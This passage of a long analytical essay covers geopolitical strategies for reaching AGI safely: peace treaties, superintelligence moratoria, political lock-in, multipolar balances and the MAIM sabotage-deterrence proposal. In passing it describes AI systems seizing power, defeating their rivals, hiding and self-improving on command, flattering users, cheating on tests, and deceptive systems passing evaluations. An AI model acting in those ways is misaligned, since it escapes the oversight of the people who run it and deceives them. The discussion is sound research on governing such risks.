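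This fits the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals, and that laggards are more dangerous than the simplest model suggests. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment cannot show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that would ruin both sides. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and used more extreme strategies than people did, so simulations with AI players are a poor substitute for experiments with people.

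## The argument that a stable peace must come first

In the race models, a leader can be more cautious when its rivals have less to fear from its success. Some writers want governments to end their hostility, rather than manage it, before anyone builds the most powerful AI. Most of the case is in two proposals, one for a universal peace treaty and the other for a twenty-year ban on superintelligence during which countries would set up lasting institutions.

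### A universal peace treaty

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, argue that superintelligence would be a catastrophic risk if it emerged in a world where war is still normal. A government might use it to conquer everyone else, or the system might go to war on its own. They think the first could lead to the second. Politicians who took over a civilian project would want it to serve their own nation, and if they hastily rewrote its goals, they could break the safeguards its engineers had built in. The system might then be ready to fight but no longer trust the people in charge of it.

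The proposed treaty has a main text and an optional protocol, and a separate convention on weapons goes with it:

- In the main text, states promise not to declare or wage war on each other, including nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war and war with AI. They take complaints to the UN, keep count of deaths in armed conflicts, and include the treaty in peace education.
- In the optional protocol, states agree to end civil wars through negotiation, with a peace commission as arbitrator.
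- The Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention forbids its members to develop or keep cyberweapons, or weapons based on AGI or superintelligence.

None of this would delay AGI. The convention bans AGI weapons but not AGI itself, so a government could keep building a general system and call it civilian. Carayannis and Draper think the treaty is probably the only social measure that could dissuade a superintelligence from a war of conquest, but they do not ask anyone to wait for it. Their paper gives more support to the view that order is helpful than to the view that it is necessary.

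Carayannis and Draper use an idea they call "conforming instrumentalism" to explain why powerful states might sign a peace treaty. The idea comes from a 2017 study by Mantilla, who read British and American archives to find out why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. One theory is that states sign treaties for their own convenience and ignore them when compliance becomes burdensome. Another is that they sign because they want to be counted among respectable states. Mantilla found both motives. American officials hoped to deny the Soviet Union a propaganda victory by ratifying first, but the Soviet Union ratified before them. British officials felt that a "civilized state" should lead on a major treaty. Carayannis and Draper expect a similar mixture of motives to work for a peace treaty if its terms are not too demanding.

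That condition is hard to meet. The Geneva Conventions protect prisoners, civilians and the wounded, which takes little power from a state, whereas a ban on AGI weapons might deny it the most powerful weapon ever made. States also made a similar promise in the UN Charter, which has forbidden them to attack each other since 1945. Yet Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, an earlier version of the paper, counts 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people and together killed nearly 30 million. The United States and China, the states most likely to build AGI, can each veto any UN Security Council action against themselves.

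The treaty would take effect once 40 UN members had ratified it. About 36 members have no armed forces, so it could come close to taking effect before any country with an army had joined. Carayannis and Draper chose a low threshold hoping that states would compete to join once the treaty gained momentum.

Carayannis and Draper also hope the treaty will influence the superintelligence. It might take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, care about its own standing among the treaty's members, and perhaps even sign. But an AI that cares what humanity wants is already partly aligned. They concede that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if the superintelligence sees the world purely as a struggle for power, so the treaty is no substitute for alignment.

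Draper originally tied the treaty to a breakthrough in fusion power, expected between 2025 and 2035. The breakthrough was supposed to give diplomats an opening like the one in 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under UN control. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but this had no noticeable effect on diplomacy. Draper also admits that the strategy cannot cope with non-state actors, which is a serious gap now that anyone can download capable models.

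### Yamakawa's conditions for AI peacekeeping

Carayannis and Draper build partly on Yamakawa (2019), who hoped that advanced AI would keep the peace among humans, since they have never managed it by themselves. Yamakawa set three conditions. The AI must run continuously and stably, it must be able to intervene in human conflicts on the basis of a common value, and people everywhere must be able to agree on at least one such value.

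Yamakawa investigated only whether the system could be stable, using a thought experiment in which a team of AI agents prepares an unknown planet for human settlement. The agents share this goal, but each works on a different part of it in different surroundings. Their smaller goals begin to clash, and they split into rival groups. As a remedy, Yamakawa proposes a system for managing goals. When two agents clash, a third decides whose goal better serves the common one, and both must obey. In an emergency, the system can suspend an agent or shut it down. Yamakawa assumes that the agents never lie or betray each other, which is much of what alignment researchers are still trying to achieve.

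This resembles the build-first position, since AI brings about the peace. But it requires a common value, so some political agreement has to come before the technology. Carayannis and Draper propose world peace as the value and the UN Charter's ban on force as the basis for intervention. On this view, people would have to agree on what AGI should protect before it is built, but they would not have to settle all their disputes.

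### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, does ask the world to wait. Its plan has three phases:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries pass laws and set up institutions that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep these controls from collapsing because of geopolitical rivalry or rogue developers.
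- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure intelligence and to engineer AI that is safe by design, as foundations for transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) under human control.

The stable order in this plan is meant to keep AI oversight working despite rivalry between states, not to end the rivalry. ControlAI also wants countries to coordinate the solution, so a peace imposed by a single winner would not meet its aims.

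### The argument in four premises

The case for putting order first depends on four premises:

1. If states build AGI while they are hostile to each other, someone will use it for war or attack to prevent it.
2. Rivalry makes builders skimp on safety.
3. Once AGI exists, a bad political starting point becomes permanent.
4. Governments can establish a stable order in time, or can hold AGI back until they do.

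War, carelessness and permanence are each a reason to want a stable world order before AGI, but governments can act on them only if they have enough time.

### War and pre-emptive attack

A hostile government could use AGI to design weapons, break into enemy networks and plan campaigns. Carayannis and Draper warn that a nuclear-armed state might strike first if it felt threatened by a rival's work on superintelligence. Alignment would not remove this danger. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, lists AI-enabled warfare and military escalation as one of three plausible routes from AI to global catastrophe. But it links human extinction most directly to loss of control over AGI, which could happen in peacetime.

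Governments have often accepted a rival's gains because preventing them would have meant war. The United States, for instance, did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb. A first strike on a nuclear power invites retaliation, and if AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious time to strike. A worried government could also sabotage a data center by hacking it, which is less likely to start a war than firing missiles.

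Those who think a stable order must come first can reply with the Lowy Institute's point that deterrence may fail if a government expects to lose its sovereignty if defeated. The danger then depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. It's reasonable to claim that war might happen, but too strong to claim that it will. A peace treaty would help only if governments could trust each other's signatures, and a government planning a surprise attack would have every reason to sign.

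### Skimping on safety

Governments reason much as the players in the race models do. *Global, selective, or both?* cites an American commission on AI and national security, which argued that the United States could not risk giving up autonomous weapons when its enemies were not doing the same. Similarly, countries can neglect safety and human rights protections in their regulation in the hope that local companies will thrive.

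Peace between governments would leave much of this competition in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still want to beat each other if the United States and China were allies, and friendly countries compete for investment too. But governments at peace would lose less by restraining their companies. Amodei assumes a dangerous rival when he warns that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. If Washington did not fear what Beijing would do with AGI, it could delay American companies by five years and the loss would mainly be some business. But common safety rules could help even between enemies, as in the race models, so this premise supports seeking an agreement first at least as well as it supports seeking a stable order first.

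### How AGI could make a political order permanent

No political order has lasted forever. Rulers die or lose their supporters, new technology upsets the balance of power, and foreign rivals invade. According to the lock-in argument, AGI could remove these causes of change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in which a feature of society is locked in from a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. A country could rewrite its laws many times after AGI and still have lost any real chance of becoming a democracy.

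Suppose that a dominant state wants to make its constitution permanent. Forethought describes how it could do so:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcement as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by making every police and military robot obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all.
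4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

The final step would be new in history because this state could consult its original interpreter at any time, whereas Americans have to argue about what Madison and Hamilton meant.

Loyalty would also become easier to secure. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. Forethought argues in earlier work that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and that AI could search vast amounts of data to find dissenters. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or hand power to AI copies of themselves. If most of the population were AI systems, rulers could design citizens who sincerely approved of them and would not need to be monitored.

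A regime would not need all these tools at the start. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for another 40. Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the danger to the regime declines. To use invented numbers, a regime with a constant 10% chance of losing power in each period will eventually lose it, although it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves with each period, the regime has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

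*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence and kept control of it, liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive the resulting distribution of power. Democratic institutions work by limiting power, and a superintelligence might give its holder more power than those institutions could limit.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues instead that AI will make dictatorships less secure in the long run. Such states rely on threats, which don't work on an AI agent. They would also have growing numbers of citizens who resented being made redundant by AI. But a regime that can align its AI has no need to threaten it. The objection is therefore strongest if alignment fails, when the regime's subjects may be in as much danger as its rulers. A permanent human dictatorship is mainly a risk if alignment succeeds, so progress on alignment makes the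 political problem more important.

One author at Forethought expects events this century to reduce the variance in how good the long-run future could be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That much lock-in would leave most of the future open, but it is enough to make the starting point matter.

The same reasoning counts against making today's order permanent. Peace settlements usually confirm existing borders and governments. If the great powers had agreed on a lasting peace in 1900 and used AGI to enforce it, colonial empires might still rule most of Africa. Today's world contains many dictatorships, and the people with most to gain from changing it would have little say in a treaty among the great powers. Having several powers would not solve this because, as Forethought points out, each could hold its share of the world indefinitely if defense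 became much easier than attack. A single world government has a different weakness, since it would have no competitors to push it to reform.

AGI could also enforce a treaty between two countries, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Neither country could then break it. But this would require AGI itself, as well as much better methods of reading an AI's goals from its weights, so it can't make the world stable before AGI.

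Such a treaty would not have to last forever. Forethought recommends aiming for a stable society that lets better ideas prevail over time, rather than for one fixed ideal. A peace settlement on these lines might have clauses that expire, or a procedure for revising its terms. But any provision for improving the order also gives a dissatisfied power a way to weaken it.

### Whether there is enough time

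Governments have struggled to agree even about AI safety. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says the Paris meeting was supposed to continue the consensus-building that began at Bletchley, but instead revealed deep divisions over international AI governance. Settling the great powers' other disputes would presumably take much longer, so establishing a stable order before AGI probably depends on delaying AGI.

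Several writers propose delaying AGI or superintelligence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants to "close the gates" to both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. This draft and *A Narrow Path* would ban only superintelligence, which would not be enough to put a stable order before AGI if developers could still build a less capable AGI in the meantime.

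The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would welcome postponing strong AI indefinitely, until it is safe, but thinks history gives little reason to expect this. There are also technical obstacles. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems. In the online discussion of the proposal, one reader objected that monitoring large data centers does not easily stop progress in algorithms, which lets developers do more with the same hardware. Another expected the rule to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule would cover only systems "found" through mathematical optimization, not code that people write. But as a reader pointed out, that seems to include nearly every useful AI system today. The rule would be even more burdensome now that AI writes most of the code at companies like Anthropic.

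### Does the delay presuppose the order?

The argument for establishing a stable order first may be circular, because holding AGI back would require much of the order that the delay is supposed to make possible. The plan usually needs a limited agreement on AI before it can start. Rivals would have to forgo a source of power, and be confident that nobody was secretly building it, while diplomats spent decades on a settlement. But if they could keep such a ban for 20 years, defection from a key agreement would already be unlikely for decades, which is a large part of what a stable world order means.

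The best reply is that governments can start small. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on AI governance argues that a short pause would give countries time to prepare a stable, long-term moratorium, and MIRI's draft treaty also builds up in stages. Two governments that distrust each other might manage a six-month pause if each could monitor the other's largest data centers. They could spend those months arranging the inspections needed for a two-year pause, and so on. This is the same process as lock-in escape velocity, applied to a ban instead of a ruler, and it has the same weakness. The ban will eventually fail unless each extension is much less likely to fail than the one before.

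Starting with a narrow agreement avoids the circularity, but it weakens the case for a wider settlement. If such an agreement lets hostile governments hold AGI back for decades, they do not need a stable world order to delay it. Otherwise, AGI will probably arrive before that order does, unless AGI is decades away anyway. A wider settlement might still be necessary when the ban ends and someone has to decide who builds AGI, who controls it and which rules it will enforce.

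### What a general peace adds to a deal on AI

A narrow agreement can directly limit computing power, provide for inspections and give safety researchers more time, which a peace treaty alone would not do. Peace could protect the agreement from other disputes between countries. A crisis over Taiwan, for example, might lead China to expel American inspectors even if both governments still wanted the AI deal. Peace would also give rivals less reason to attack when the ban ended and one of them began to build AGI.

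Delaying AGI may also require fewer countries to agree than preventing an arms race in AI weapons. A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers and might be enough to delay AGI. AI weapons are easier to build, and *Global, selective, or both?* argues that only global agreements can prevent an arms race, because if even one country starts, others have an incentive to follow.

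The two kinds of agreement can also conflict over the use of force. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty, states could impose sanctions on countries developing superintelligence and, if other methods failed, carry out narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities. The Universal Global Peace Treaty would forbid such attacks and send the complaint to the UN. Governments that wanted both treaties would have to write an exception into the peace treaty. A country could abuse that exception by claiming that its enemy's data center was a superintelligence project. Without the exception, a powerful state that broke the AI ban might face little more than sanctions and disapproval.

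## The argument that several powers must remain until AGI is built

A powerful state may restrain itself without any treaty if its rivals are strong enough to resist it. The plurality condition, which even hostile powers can meet, relies on this kind of restraint.

### What a single winner could do

An organization that alone controlled AGI could impose values on the world that much of it rejects. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay linked to the Foresight Institute, which funds work on new technologies, adds that ruthless people would seek control of such an organization and would be good at getting it. A single project would also be a tempting target for attack or extortion. And it would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many competitors would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to pass.

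A democratic winner might not be much safer. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training program decides to seize power. If the superintelligence obeyed its controller, nobody at home could stop them. A foreign state with its own AGI might hold out, but it would be protecting itself, and Americans could still end up under a dictatorship. Having several states limits how far one tyrant's power extends but doesn't prevent tyranny inside any of them.

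Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the same danger within the West. It very tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. However, rival companies in one country are a weak substitute for rival states, since a determined government could take control of all of them.

Several powers can also correct mistakes that a single power might make permanent. If one country puts AGI in charge of its courts and the results are terrible, other countries can see this and choose differently. Alignment has advanced largely by trial and error. Developers release a model, find that it flatters users or cheats on tests, and train the next one differently. If the first AGI took over the world, developers would not get to train another, but if it failed while it had comparable rivals,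 they might be able to contain it and learn from the failure.

Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, has a more general reason to prefer many centers of power. In *Distributed vs centralized agents*, he argues that centralized agents are more efficient, while distributed agents, whose parts act autonomously, are more robust. Robustness means doing well in situations that nobody predicted, so it is hard to define mathematically. If Ngo is right, formal models may favor centralization partly because efficiency is easier to model. He has also suggested that people expect one power to dominate partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine.

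Ngo criticizes the scenario *AI 2040* for similarly taking an eventual race between the United States and China as given, which makes the choice not to race look naive. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, which quotes this criticism, replies that there are precedents for racing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests only in 1963, after the largest bomb ever tested and the Cuban missile crisis. More recently, Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" in safety, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with only weaker rules, and xAI did not follow. These examples are good evidence that rivals often race, but not that one of them has to win, and both powers survived the Soviet-American race.

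### Governments that favor a multipolar order

Several governments oppose one country dominating AI, though more for reasons of fairness and influence than alignment. China says it wants an "equal and orderly multipolar world". In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it said that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and objected to exclusive blocs that hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and China proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. That same month, the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China, called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that he would not want anyone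 to have a monopoly.

These statements are calls for access to the technology and a say in its rules, not for delaying AGI until a multipolar order is secure. They also suit countries that are behind, since a state that trails in both models and computing power has an obvious interest in a world where nobody wins outright. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it makes the promises hard to judge. Putin said that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader, which is an easy promise for a country that is unlikely to lead. A better test would be whether a country kept supporting equal access after it had moved ahead.

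### One aligned system in ten

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that several superintelligences would be safer than one. They count AI systems rather than states, and assume that each system seeks power and can improve itself. In their thought experiment, every new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be better off in the second case, because the aligned systems would advocate for them and even a weak party can gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

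The advantage would be large if each system's alignment were independent of the others'. If each of ten systems had a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one was aligned would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 50 systems, it would be over 99%.

But real systems might fail together. If every developer uses the same alignment method, and the method has a 10% chance of working, then either all ten systems are aligned or none are. The chance that at least one is aligned is 10%, the same as with a single system. In an intermediate case, there might be an 80% chance that the systems all succeed or fail together and a 20% chance that they are independent. The chance of at least one aligned system among ten is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65, or about 21%. Adding more systems could never raise it above 28%.

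Today's developers train similar kinds of neural network on much of the same text and read each other's research. Chinese companies also train models on the outputs of American models, which could pass on some of the same flaws. Attempts by separate states might be more independent than attempts by companies in one city, since states have different laws, languages and secrets. But if several powers all copied the same design, the world would get little of the protection in the thought experiment.

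The other weak point is the idea that a minority of aligned systems can protect people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognize that it may take a "critical mass" of them, and their argument is very sensitive to how large that is. If each of ten independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least two are aligned is 26%, which is still better than the 10% chance with a single system. The chance of at least three is 7%, which is worse, and the chance of at least five is only 0.2%.

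Larger populations make the result more extreme. Out of 100 independent systems, at least five will be aligned about 98% of the time, but at least 20 will be aligned only about 0.2% of the time. A large population is therefore almost certainly safe if people need less than a tenth of it to be aligned. If they need more than a tenth, it is almost certainly unsafe, whereas a single system would give them a one-in-ten chance. The outcome then depends on how much an aligned minority can achieve, and that depends on whether defense is easier than attack. One misaligned system that can release an engineered plague might do irreparable harm even if nine others are aligned.

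Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that people could be a "civilian casualty" if superintelligences fight each other for a long time. People take the risk of relying on one system only once, but the risk of war among many systems recurs every year. If the yearly chance of a war that destroys humanity were 1%, even a world that began with every advantage would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 10% chance of lasting 230 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems only tentatively, and their preference depends on such wars being rare.

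### Whether the second system survives

A world with several AGIs has to get past the period when there is only one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a contest between the time the first AGI needs to prepare a disabling attack (A), the time the second needs to prepare a defense (D), and the lag between them (L). The first can attack after time A. The second is safe after L + D, because it starts later. A single system therefore ends up in control if

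A < L + D.

The time each system needs after it first appears before it can attack or defend doesn't matter if it is the same for both. One system is nearly certain to prevail if the lag between the two averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days, and a defense takes about 3. The chance that one prevails falls to about 0.3% if the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30.

If the second AGI came seven months after the first, like the average gap between American and Chinese AI models, the first would win and end plurality if it could prepare its attack in less than seven months plus the defender's preparation time. But in the model, defenders start preparing only when the second AGI is ready, and states can start much earlier. They can hide submarines, keep military networks off the internet and use ordinary AI to find flaws in their software. If these defenses still work against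 an AGI, the lag hardly matters. A nuclear arsenal can therefore make a country independent enough without any AI of its own, but only until somebody's AGI can find its submarines, disable its warheads or intercept its missiles.

Cyberwarfare may favor attackers at first. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender is safe only after finding and fixing most or all of the flaws, so heavy spending helps defense more. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives seL4 as an example of very secure software that already exists. It is the core of an operating system, and its developers have proved mathematically that it keeps programs strictly separated. Autonomous vehicles that used it withstood hackers in a DARPA challenge. A whole country is much harder to secure because it also has old power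 stations and careless employees.

Anyone who wants plurality could try to shorten the lag, slow attacks or speed up defenses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a shorter lag if more projects are trying to build AGI. But in the race models, more competitors and smaller leads usually mean less caution, so shortening the lag this way could make every project more dangerous, a drawback that better defenses do not have.

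Economics may also make it harder for several powers to remain. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that progress through scaling favors ever larger data centers, which few countries can afford. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers outcomes ranging from competitors soon catching up with the first AGI project to that project becoming a de facto world government.

### The advantage of striking first

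Solving alignment could make it more dangerous for several powers to have AGI. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first AGIs will probably follow their owners' orders, because people who run AGI projects like power and because obedience is easier to build than good values. The first owner could try to stop everyone else from getting AGI. But if AI is improving fairly slowly, this would take sabotage and constant monitoring, which might fail or start a nuclear war. If the owner doesn't take that risk, AGI will spread, and eventually someone will tell an AGI to hide, build factories, improve itself and attack.

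Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, where each player does better by betraying the others whatever they do, though all would prefer that nobody did. The first to attack probably wins, so peaceful owners lose to vicious ones. Herd thinks a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, but not indefinitely. Nuclear deterrence has worked so far with only nine armed states. If each owner had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of an attack that year would be about 3% with three owners, 9% with nine and 63% with a hundred.

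The comparison is too pessimistic if victims can hit back. Say that winning is worth 1 to a government, continued peace is worth 0.5, and destruction is worth −10. Let p be the chance that a surprise attack disarms the rival completely, with destruction as the result if it doesn't. A government that is sure its rival will stay peaceful should attack only if

p − 10(1 − p) > 0.5,

which means that p must be above about 95%. But if the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will strike first, peace is worth less and the threshold falls to 86%. If it thinks the chance is 50%, an attack with a 48% chance of success looks better than waiting. Fear can therefore cause a war that neither side wants, and defenses that survive a surprise attack are useful partly because they reassure both sides.

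AGI might also help rival powers cooperate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. Such programs can cooperate even in a game they play only once, because each can check that the other will do the same. But with current methods, nobody can reliably read an AI's intentions from its weights, and a government could show its rival one AGI while hiding another.

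Herd expects the first groups with AGI to see these dangers and try to stop it from spreading, and hopes they will do so through a global moratorium and a promise to share the benefits. Stopping the spread would reduce the number of AGI owners, perhaps to one.

### Whether a balance among hostile powers can last

Suppose several hostile powers survive the arrival of AGI. For the balance between them to be permanent, they must keep their armies as AI improves, and no one can ever gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. This must hold every year, even after the powers have built superintelligence and expanded into space. If the balance has a 1% chance of breaking each year, it is more likely than not to break within 70 years. A war might produce one victor, an AI might defeat everyone, or the powers might merge into a peaceful coalition strong enough to overrule any country outside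 it.

A reader of Ngo's essay makes a similar objection, that control by one agent is a stable equilibrium and a multipolar world is not, because an AI that could stop its rivals from catching up would do so. Wei Dai, another reader, adds that agents with identical values can cooperate easily because they have no reason to lie to each other, so copies of one AI might outcompete a more varied population. Ngo replies that even two agents with the same values may not trust each other, because neither can be sure that the other shares them.

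Weaker powers can also restore balance by combining against one that gets ahead. If three powers have 40%, 30% and 30% of the world's strength, the strongest can beat either of the others alone but not both together, so a small lead is harder to turn into domination. But the weaker powers have to notice the danger and form an alliance before the leader has more than half of the world's strength, and an intelligence explosion might not give them time. There also has to be a third power. In AI there are only two, the United States and China, so the balance between them can't rely on anyone else joining the weaker side, unless other states' nuclear weapons give them enough power to make a difference.

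The yearly risk could also decline as governments become friendlier or defenses improve, so the balance might last much longer than a constant 1% suggests. Bertrand Russell expected world government or catastrophe by the end of the twentieth century unless something unforeseen happened, and neither came. The plurality condition also requires a balance only until AGI has been built safely. That might take ten or twenty years, and at a risk of 1% a year, a balance has about an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. Doubts about permanence are a bigger problem for the view that plurality should protect human freedom for centuries afterwards.

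Competition could reduce human influence even if the balance of power holds. A general who insists on approving every order will lose to one who lets an AI decide in milliseconds. Companies that keep human managers may lose customers to those that don't. Each government can have a good reason to hand a little more control to AI, and none can stop alone without falling behind, so people could eventually stop making the important decisions.

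A similar pressure would favor AI systems that spend nothing on people. If two blocs start at equal size, and one grows at 10% a year while the other grows at 9% because it spends more on human welfare, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century and nearly 100 times as large after five. The cost of looking after people might become trivial in a much richer world, and a reputation for keeping promises could attract allies. But several powers can check each other's ambitions only by competing, and competition doesn't ensure that they care for their own citizens, so they would need common limits on what they hand over to AI.

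### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states prevent one another from winning by threatening to wreck any project that comes close. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. It works in three steps:

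1. **Detect.** Each state uses spies, satellites and hacking to watch for a rival's bid for dominance, such as a project to reach superintelligence by recursive self-improvement.
2. **Threaten.** It makes clear that it will sabotage such a project.
3. **Escalate.** If the project continues, the state begins with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. It can then attack power supplies or cooling systems openly, bomb the data center, or threaten other targets.

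If the threats are believable, a bid for dominance is a waste of money, and nobody makes one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think something like this already exists, because data centers are so easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want states to build data centers far from cities, use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

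Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a country to act on incomplete evidence. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, but under MAIM it must act before its rival's AI is finished.

Satellites can photograph large data centers and their power lines, and Epoch AI can estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from the outside. It is much harder to tell whether the chips are serving chatbots, running climate models or training a superintelligence. A developer can keep its strongest model in-house, and a better algorithm can fit on a memory stick. If AI research accelerates enough, the decisive step might also take less time than a government needs to gather evidence and agree on a response.

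Mistakes would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency detects 90% of those but also raises the alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. Of every 1,000 suspicious projects, it will report 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Inspections would reduce these mistakes more than extra missiles would.

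It's also hard to decide what should trigger sabotage. A limit on the computing power of a single training run is easy to define but misses progress in algorithms. Automated AI research is closer to the real danger, but it increases gradually, and if that is the threshold, American companies have already crossed it. A government that waits until superintelligence exists will probably act too late. An ambitious rival can exploit any vague threshold by advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

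Dispersed computing weakens the threat further. A project can train across several sites and keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so destroying one building may delay it by only a few weeks. Concentrated sites are better targets, and the biggest are in the United States. But sabotage might not help the weaker side. If the United States has nine units of compute for every one that China has, and each destroys 0.9 units of the other's, the American advantage rises from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. China's threat would be much more effective if it focused on a few critical targets than if it led to a contest to destroy hardware, and China would have to expect retaliation either way.

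The worst danger is war. A cyberattack that spoils a training run may look like a software bug, but bombing a data center on American or Chinese soil would be an act of war between nuclear powers. If the attacker limits itself to minor sabotage, the builder may repair the damage and continue. The Lowy Institute's objection to nuclear deterrence also applies here, since a desperate government might finish its project despite the risk of escalation. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that even a credible prospect of one side taking over could provoke an attack. MAIM is meant to remove that prospect, but it also commits governments to attack when they suspect a rival could take over.

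These problems make MAIM more plausible as a way to gain time than as a lasting order. Neither side can be confident that a secret bid would succeed, so both may prefer to negotiate. The threat of sabotage could then support an agreement on inspections, which would make mistaken sabotage less likely.

### More than two guardians

In a multi-sovereign version of this scheme, several governments would share the power to stop a dangerous project. They might each threaten sabotage from outside, or they might run one AGI project together, with every member holding a key that the system needs to continue. A member of the joint project could stop it by withholding its key, without bombing anyone.

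More guardians are harder to deceive or bribe all at once, but they also raise more false alarms. Suppose five governments each detect 90% of real bids and wrongly suspect 10% of harmless projects. If their errors are independent and any one of them can order a stop, they will stop 41% of harmless projects. Requiring two to agree reduces this to 8% and still catches more than 99% of real bids. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because allies share intelligence and their errors would overlap.

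The number of members of a joint project who must agree to a decision should depend on what they are deciding. Letting any member stop the project from switching on a more capable system encourages caution, but war becomes more likely if one member alone can order an airstrike. The project could therefore give each member a veto over the next training run but require several members to agree before using force against an outsider. It would still need protection against a host country that seizes the building and against members who secretly build their own AGI.

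### Before, during or after

Having several powers matters least while AGI is still distant. Several nuclear powers already exist, and having multiple states does not directly help researchers understand alignment. Creating more AI powers in advance would add competitors, which usually raises the risk in models of an AI race. The main reason to preserve the balance early is that it might be impossible to restore later.

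The case for keeping several powers is stronger while AGI is being built. Nobody knows yet whether the system is aligned, and its owner may not be strong enough to ignore objections. Other powers could demand another safety test, a share of control or a halt. They don't need their own AGI for this, so they could all take part in one project instead of racing. But they need leverage that the builder can't remove, such as secure nuclear forces, control over the supply of chips or a key to the system.

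Even then, keeping AI under control does not strictly require several powers, since a lone builder might get alignment right. The case for needing several powers is much stronger if "safe" also means that nobody can dominate everyone else, because a lone builder might choose to be generous but nobody could force it to be.

After AGI is built, the value of having several powers depends on whether the technology makes defense easier than attack. If it does, several powers can protect their independence and keep any one set of values from becoming permanent. If attack is easier, each additional owner of AGI is another government that might strike first. The powers that supervised AGI's construction might then be safer if they gave up separate control of their most dangerous systems. They would have to agree on the terms while they were still roughly equal.

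## What history shows about balances of power and agreements made before a technology

The plurality condition assumes that a balance among several powers can last until someone has built AGI safely. The order-first claim assumes that governments can settle their relations before a dangerous technology arrives. History offers some evidence on both assumptions, but there are few cases, and nuclear weapons make those after 1945 hard to compare with earlier ones.

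### Two powers or many

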